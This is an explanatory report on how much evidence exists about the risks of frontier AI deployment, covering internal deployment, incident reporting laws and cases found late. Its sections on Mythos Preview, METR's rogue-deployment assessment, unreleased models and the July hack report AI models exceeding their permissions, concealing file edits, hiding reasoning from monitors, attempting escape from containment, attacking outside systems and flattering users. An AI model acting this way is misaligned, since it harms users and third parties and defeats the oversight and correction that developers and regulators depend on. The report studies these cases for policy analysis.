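| Share of the average OpenAI employee's tokens that went through Codex | August 2025 to June 2026 | From under 10% to over 85% | OpenAI |
| Codex users who aren't developers, individual accounts | August 2025 to June 2026 | 137 times as many | OpenAI |
| Codex users who aren't developers, accounts at organisations | August 2025 to June 2026 | 189 times as many | OpenAI |
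| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research division | May to mid-August 2026 | From under 1 to 3.1 | OpenAI |
| Share of projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with coding-agent activity | Since late 2025 | More than doubled | Anthropic |

A 137-fold increase in under ten months is a doubling about every six weeks, but it started from a low base, so the resulting number may still be fairly small. OpenAI's employees are also far from typical workers, since they make Codex and have broad access to it. Still, the order in which they adopted it is informative. Engineers moved gradually over most of a year. Lawyers and recruiters started later but switched much faster, and most of their use went through Codex by about April 2026.

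People are also handing over bigger jobs. By May 2026, about 70% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight hours. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a median turn of 45 seconds. OpenAI used a model to estimate how long the requests would take a person, and it calls the estimates directional rather than exact. The percentages also don't measure how often users made such requests or whether the agent succeeded.

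Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to buy and install things. Factories had to replace their steam engines and rearrange their machines before electricity helped them much. AI developers, by contrast, can use one update to give a new capability to everyone who already has their app. Institutions will still slow down official use in courts and hospitals, but their rules won't slow down criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, such as better security for the systems that attackers target. Slow adoption gives defenders time to build those defences if they know what to defend against.

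A field that adopts AI agents slowly may also learn about them slowly. If hospitals barely used agents for five years, there would be time to test them and write rules, but almost no record of what agents do in hospitals. Experience with agents in software development will only partly carry over, because nurses often can't test an agent's output the way programmers can.

Use may rise quickly with little warning. In OpenAI's research division, agents went from working fewer hours than the human staff to working three times as many in under three months. If a company published its usage figures twice a year, a change like this could happen entirely between two reports.

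## Models held back or released to a few

The usage figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish mostly describe models that anyone can buy. When only the developer uses a model, outsiders don't get those figures, complaints from customers, or tests by independent researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also lists press coverage and scrutiny from competitors among the signals that regulators lose.

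The version that staff use may also differ from the one the public gets. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read private code or start the training of other models. If the public version later behaves well, that is therefore only weak evidence about what happened inside the company.

Insiders are much better placed to notice harms. They know who every user is, can keep complete logs, and can ask a colleague what a strange request was for, so for them d, the chance that a harm gets noticed and recorded, can be close to 1. They can also retrain the model before anyone else depends on it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented example.

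### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that it would be far more capable than earlier models and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. According to the model's system card (a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and known faults), Anthropic therefore kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. Anthropic had never done this before. The testers ran about a dozen checks, found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

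Staff got access to the model on 24 February 2026, and the public heard about it on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was therefore in internal use for at least six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it.

In internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down every similar job at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. It posted internal code on a public website against a user's wishes. In another case it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. Nearly all the incidents,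 including the worst, involved versions earlier than the one it gave to partners in April.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated tester has difficulty simulating the very long working sessions in which the problems occurred, and a test limited to a few people can't cover the variety of tasks that a whole company will give the model. The worst behaviours were also rare. Among the earlier versions, automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic's standard behavioural audit has 2,300 simulated sessions, so it would have about a 0.2% chance of including something that happens once in a million sessions. Testers improve those odds by building situations in which a model is more likely to misbehave, but they can only build situations they have thought of.

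The tests were also misleading because every version of Mythos Preview looked less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, whenever Anthropic tested the model's inclinations separately from its abilities. The added danger came from the model's greater abilities and the more ambitious jobs people gave it as a result, so it could do more damage overall even if it misbehaved less often.

Some outside partners had also tried early versions on a small scale, and they reported no serious incidents of this kind. Anyone relying only on their reports would not have known that such incidents had occurred. The partners may have used the model less or for less risky work, or they may have lacked the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its own logs. The few dozen incidents are public only because Anthropic decided to publish them.

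### What the selected partners found

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find security flaws in that software before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

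Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, have checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

This is far better evidence about a capability than ordinary public use would provide, because nearly every use exercised that capability. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because the partners were looking for vulnerabilities in software they wanted to protect. Their results give some idea of what a capable attacker could find, but not of how many attackers there would be or how well safeguards would stop them.

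The public also learned about these findings late. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's maintainers can fix it. Anthropic acknowledged that published flaws therefore lag behind what models can do. By 22 May, the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic didn't know all of its users, either. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that a few people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced and kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers. Restricted access is supposed to keep such users out, and Anthropic had no say in what they did with the model.

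Access has since widened, but only to selected organisations. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It then released its next model in two forms. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It describes Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. An update, Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

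Millions of people can use Fable 5, and their use can show how it behaves in ordinary work and how well the safeguards hold. But hardly any of that use will exercise the blocked capabilities, so even a long clean record for Fable 5 would provide little evidence about Mythos 5.

### Models with no planned release

Some models don't even reach selected partners. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos 5 and "heavily" used within the company for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

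But Anthropic also admitted that it was less sure than before what its model could do, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

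In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some sources said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

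An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training one recent model to improve security.

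Outsiders can check some of the claims about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the internal models are almost certainly very capable. The claims about containment are much harder to judge. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not represent companies with thousands of employees, although they are in a position to know. Companies also have far less reason to publish a list of the times their models broke out of a test environment than to publicize the proof of a famous theorem.

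Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. In a September letter to the company, he wrote that its reply didn't address this question and complained that it hadn't released the logs he had requested (Casar, 2026).

Having all the logs also doesn't ensure that a company's safeguards cover everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the same August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on chats with contractors. An outsider who knew Anthropic had such filters would probably have assumed they were on.

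### METR's inspection of four companies

Companies can let a few outsiders examine internal models that others can't see. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

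METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

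The four companies had no right to approve the final report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but the companies still controlled much of what went into the report. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and dropped out. If one with embarrassing problems had left, the industry would have looked safer than it was.

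Participants could also redact private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies it evaluates. Its conclusion is still valuable because these pressures would mostly make a report too mild, yet METR found small rogue deployments plausible at some of the world's leading AI companies.

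Even so, METR's conclusion covers only the month in which Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its staff. By August, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2.

### What companies have to report

Companies can refuse voluntary inspections, but laws in California and New York impose requirements on large developers. As of April 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, these developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

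Kwon and Casper examined these laws in January 2026, together with the European rules and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps, one of which concerns scope. Neither state's law defines "extensively", so a developer can argue that thousands of employees are still trying a model out. Kwon and Casper think that most working internal models probably fall under the EU's AI Act. But developers have to write a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For purely internal models, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

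Timing is another problem, because internal models keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on company code and give it new tools in February. By March the model could be considerably more capable, but if the company considered each change minor, it wouldn't have to report anything until the next summary was due.

The last gap is in the information available to officials. The state laws require summaries of test results, not the results themselves, and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but only if they know the model exists. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where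 companies submit their plans before a drug trial begins.

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report to fill some of these gaps. A company would have to write one if an internal system posed a higher risk than anything it had released, for example because the system was more capable or had fewer safeguards. The company would use the same three headings as METR to explain why internal use was acceptably safe, and would include the best arguments against that conclusion. It would have 14 days to update the report if a new model or a serious incident undermined that explanation. It would also report every three months to catch small changes that add up. Details of how the company guards against its own staff would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could learn from them.

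Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list specific facts that companies should disclose, including how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the company's internal AI computing goes to internally deployed models. Companies will object that such facts reveal trade secrets, or that rivals will speed up when they see how much a competitor has automated. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that this wouldn't protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming, though disclosure is arguably meant to alert regulators to such practices.

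These proposals would help with scope and timing more than with verification, since most of the facts would still come from the company. They also seem to omit how much the company used the model in total. A regulator needs that total to turn a list of incidents into a rate, and can't get it from a share of computing.

### Whether release in stages teaches enough

Developers often defend staged release as a way to learn about a model while little is at stake. The idea became well known in 2019, when OpenAI worried that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to produce spam and fake news. It released a small version in February and larger ones over the following months while it watched for misuse. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model. OpenAI later turned this into a general policy called iterative deployment, releasing models step by step to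 learn from real use and give society time to adapt.

GPT-2 is weak evidence that holding models back works, because an immediate release would probably have gone just as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the caution reasonable, since OpenAI didn't know what the model could do. Mythos Preview, by contrast, posed a specific danger because it could find ways to break into almost any software.

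Mythos Preview is a better argument for releasing models in stages. Six weeks of internal use uncovered behaviour that the tests had missed, and Anthropic was able to retrain the model before any wider release. The restricted phase then gave defenders a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and attackers would not be able to exploit flaws that partners had fixed by then.

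Critics of the method object that a few vetted users are unlike the public, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A programme with 20,000 users would have only about a one-in-five chance of including such a person, even without vetting, while a public release to 100 million people would include about a thousand. However long the restricted phase lasted, it would provide almost no evidence about what those thousand would do. The objection is much weaker for accidents, because careful professionals can trigger them too, as Anthropic's own staff did.

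A release is also hard to undo. A developer can't take back copies of a model that people have downloaded. It can suspend access to a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos 5 because of US export controls. But that doesn't erase what people have already learned from the model, such as flaws in a bank's software. Staged release therefore helps least with problems that only the last stage can reveal.

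Finally, some harms can happen before any release. Delaney and colleagues worry that an internal model, or an employee using one, could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of later models or steal a copy of the model. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A cautious public release does nothing to prevent harms like these, because the stakes are high from the first day of internal use.

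Keeping models in-house permanently would avoid the dangers of release, but developers would lose some of their own evidence about risk. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals partly because earlier models, made in similar ways, had shown no sign of such goals in very heavy use. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. If the strongest models were never released to the public, the last widely used model would fall further behind with each generation, and the argument would keep weakening.

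One compromise is to slow developers' internal use of new models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote earlier in 2026 that the cyber risks of models like Mythos Preview wouldn't be the last, and that biological risks might soon follow. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Such a wait would have affected Mythos Preview, because six weeks after staff first got the model, Anthropic was already using it widely in research and in training other models.

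How much anyone would learn during the wait depends on how much people used the model. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions requires about three million sessions, or 50,000 a day for 60 days. A large developer could plausibly manage that with its own staff and agents. But the wait would rule out the work that worries Amodei, in which a model helps build its successor. Evidence about how the model behaves in that work would have to come from tests and simulations, or from the first days after the wait ended.

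## Incident records and misuse reports

Outsiders who can't see a company's logs can still study the harms that have come to light. Public databases collect them mostly from news reports, developers describe some of the misuse they catch, and a few laws now require companies to report the worst cases.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether an AI system seems to have played a part in harm or near harm, and group articles about the same event into one incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that such databases have little support from industry or government, and often lack details that would help prevent a repeat. A news story about a chatbot's dangerous advice rarely includes which version of the model gave it, and the journalist can't find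 out how many other people got the same advice.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. It draws on news articles, and an AI model writes the summaries. This makes it fast, but it tracks news coverage, which isn't the same as harm. One entry, the OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on an article about a security survey in which 32% of organisations had suffered a certain kind of breach. According to the monitor's own explanation, the article doesn't report a specific AI incident. Another entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is based on an article mainly about the need for regulation. A count of entries can therefore include one entry for hundreds of breaches and another for a political reaction to already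 known events.

According to Stanford's AI Index, the AI Incident Database gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, but people also used it more and journalists wrote about it more. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled to 200 million in the nine months to August 2024. If relevant use also doubled, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if it grew by only 20%, they rose by 30%. Nobody can tell from the database which is closer to the truth. Many of its incidents involve deepfakes or driverless cars rather than chatbots. Driverless-car companies count their miles, but nobody counts the deepfakes people make.

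### What developers publish about misuse

Developers see far more misuse than journalists do. They ban the abusive accounts they find and decide which cases to describe in public. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, or about two a month. The company had 800 million weekly users by then.

The number depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and which cases it considers worth publishing. To turn it into a rate, readers would need to know how many accounts the investigators checked and how often they miss misuse. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that developers may lack adequate monitoring to notice when their own models do real harm.

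The nonprofit Partnership on AI examined more than 150 documents to find out what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. The leading companies had made significant progress on sharing usage data, but only moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. The other organisations had made limited progress on this reporting.

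Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Companies give more attention to feedback about security than about broader safety concerns. The review also objects that, under new laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly share information with officials in private. That may help regulators, but not independent researchers who want to check a company's claims.

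### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code. Its investigators spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. They banned accounts as they identified them, and notified the authorities and the affected organisations.

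Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the users belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made the attackers' job harder by exaggerating its results, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

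Anthropic could see what the accounts asked for and what Claude did in response, which is much more than investigators usually learn about a spy agency's methods. But it couldn't see what the attackers did without Claude, such as choosing the targets or studying the stolen data. The 80% to 90% is therefore best read as Claude's share of the work Anthropic could see, and its share of the whole operation was probably lower.

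Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account because it named no victims and published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people like Anthropic's leaders of using dubious studies to scare governments into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second.

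These are fair criticisms of the evidence, and the estimate of Claude's share deserves the most doubt. Anthropic is much less likely to have been wrong that the campaign happened. Doubts about whether models could do such work also look weaker now, since OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company during a test in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

Anthropic caught the campaign because the attackers used Claude, and Anthropic was monitoring its use. It acknowledged that it could see only how people use Claude, but thought the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models too. Estimating the total number of such campaigns from this one requires knowing what share of such groups use Claude and what share of those Anthropic catches, and nobody knows either figure. If both shares were half, the estimate would be about four campaigns. If both were a tenth, it would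 be about 100.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer has no account to ban and no logs to read, so nobody could have written Anthropic's report if the spies had used such a model.

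The developer of an open model can count downloads, but a single copy might serve nobody or a million people. Some companies run open models for paying customers and could monitor how they are used, though an attacker who wanted privacy would avoid such a service. The remaining evidence comes from police and victims. Police may find a model on a suspect's computer, and a victim may suspect that software wrote a fraudulent message but can seldom tell from the message alone which model wrote it. Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice, and that this reduces reporting.

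A lack of misuse reports about open models is therefore almost no evidence that criminals avoid them. Criminals have a good reason to prefer them, and better monitoring by companies such as Anthropic may push more misuse to open models, where it is harder to detect. If so, threat reports could become rarer even as misuse grows.

Open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, which limits what attackers can do with them. But OpenAI wrote after the July hack that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Researchers can test open models without anyone's permission, so the public can learn a lot about their abilities, even though it learns very little about how people use them.

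### What companies have to report

California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents". According to the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws, there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
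- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but gives companies less time. The European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring.

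| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
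| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | 15 days, 10 if someone may have died, or 2 for critical infrastructure and widespread violations |

Both states apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, these companies face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They must also register with the state, which opened its portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027. Wei and Heim also list reporting rules in South Korea and in China, where companies must report "illegal content" to the government.

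In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says companies that sign it agree to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, including before release. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* sets out the deadlines for high-risk systems, but these will probably matter less for now. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

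Neither state has yet published a count of reported incidents. Both exempt the reports from public-records laws and promise only anonymous annual summaries, which California will produce from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because some might have gone unreported. The chair of a California legislative committee said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

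At the same hearing, a state official said that the July hack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm that is severe or physical, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to solve the task, and it is even less clear that the hack showed such a risk. A company would often have to investigate to settle these questions, but the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

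OpenAI chose to disclose that its agents were responsible, which is how the public found out. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. In response to criticism, the state office that receives the reports said the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That office has a point, because a much lower threshold could bring in an enormous number of reports. In September, Mills reported for Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources counted attempts to get past safeguards or avoid monitors, whether or not they succeeded. Some incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known real-world harm.

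Unlike most counts of AI incidents, this one comes with some indication of how many runs might be behind it. Mills notes that companies such as Anthropic conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, where escaping was the only way to complete the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. So the total could come from a low rate in a huge number of deliberately difficult tests, or from a higher rate in real work. The companies could show which by publishing separate counts for tests and ordinary use, along with the number of runs for each.

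### What drug safety can teach

Medicine has collected reports of this kind for decades. In the United States, drug manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions still went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so the true number of reactions might be about 6 to 50 times the number of reports.

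Regulators nevertheless get useful warnings from such poor data, because they compare reports with other reports. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it**

If liver failure appears in 5% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 5 and someone should investigate. This ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people took the drug. If doctors report only 6% of every kind of reaction for every drug, the ratio stays the same.

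The same calculation could work for AI. If 5% of complaints about one chatbot concerned self-harm, compared with 1% for its competitors, that would be a good reason to look at its logs. But publicity can distort the ratio, because a famous lawsuit will prompt more complaints of the same kind. And if every chatbot has the same fault, the ratio will be close to 1 however much harm they all do.

Reports also work badly for harms that are already common without the product. Doctors prescribed the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a clinical trial showed in 2004 that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few doctors would have blamed a pill for an older patient's heart attack. Graham and colleagues at the FDA later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If chatbots make depression or fraud slightly more common,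 incident reports will probably miss the increase. To detect it, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

Proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from several industries. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose starting with mandatory reports of a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports of everything else, because broad or vague requirements can swamp a system with poor data. Wei and Heim admire American aviation's voluntary reporting system. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. People report more freely to an organisation that can't punish them, so Wei and Heim suggest that learning from mistakes and holding companies responsible may need separate systems.

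Even a good copy of the drug system would lack some of its advantages. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but someone using a company's customer-service chatbot may not know whose model it runs on, and the model may change the next week. Health authorities can also use prescriptions to estimate how many people take a drug. AI developers could publish similar figures on how often people use their models for particular kinds of work, but the proposals focus more on collecting incidents than on counting uses.

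### Whether few recorded incidents justify waiting

Opponents of early regulation often point out that the feared harms haven't happened. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". The bill would have required leading developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and to have outside auditors check their safety practices every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

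There is a good argument for waiting. Gailmard and colleagues say that without data on real use, it is hard to tell speculative concerns from real harms or to write rules that don't restrict beneficial uses. Stanford HAI makes a related argument that incident reporting would let governments fill only the gaps in the law that exist. The absence of any AI-assisted mass killing, which would be very hard to miss, is also evidence about the models people have used so far.

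Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies control much of it and choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to measure immediate, familiar harms than gradual or unprecedented ones. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. Casper and colleagues still want governments to consider evidence, and they want the first rules to produce more of it, for example by requiring companies to register models, report incidents and let independent experts assess the risks.

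A badly designed reporting rule can reduce the evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that the July hack proved his critics wrong. It showed that AI agents can escape their developer's control and attack a stranger, which some of those critics had called science fiction. But it injured nobody, and is much weaker evidence about the mass deaths that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

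A low incident count is a poor reason to delay reporting rules, because without them the count will stay low whether or not the harm is rare. A low count is a better reason to delay expensive restrictions, but only if people would notice the harm and trace it to AI, and only if many people have already used the capability.

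## Cases that came to light late

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a problem with an AI model took days, weeks or months to come to light. The developers have published fairly full accounts that make it possible to see what exposed each problem and which earlier check could have caught it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each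 week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching a new version of its model. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The only concerns came from the expert testers who talk to each new model, some of whom said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

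The trial with users failed because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these. The trial also shared a bias with the training, because OpenAI had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more sycophantic. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model.

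Someone testing OpenAI's model for flattery could probably have found it in a few hundred conversations, so it didn't need hundreds of millions of users to appear. Mass use helped reveal it because some users objected to something that OpenAI's measurements didn't cover.

OpenAI also wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery may do more harm when someone asks about a plan to cut off their family than when they ask about a poem. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over such problems even when the ratings are good.

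### Users in a mental health crisis

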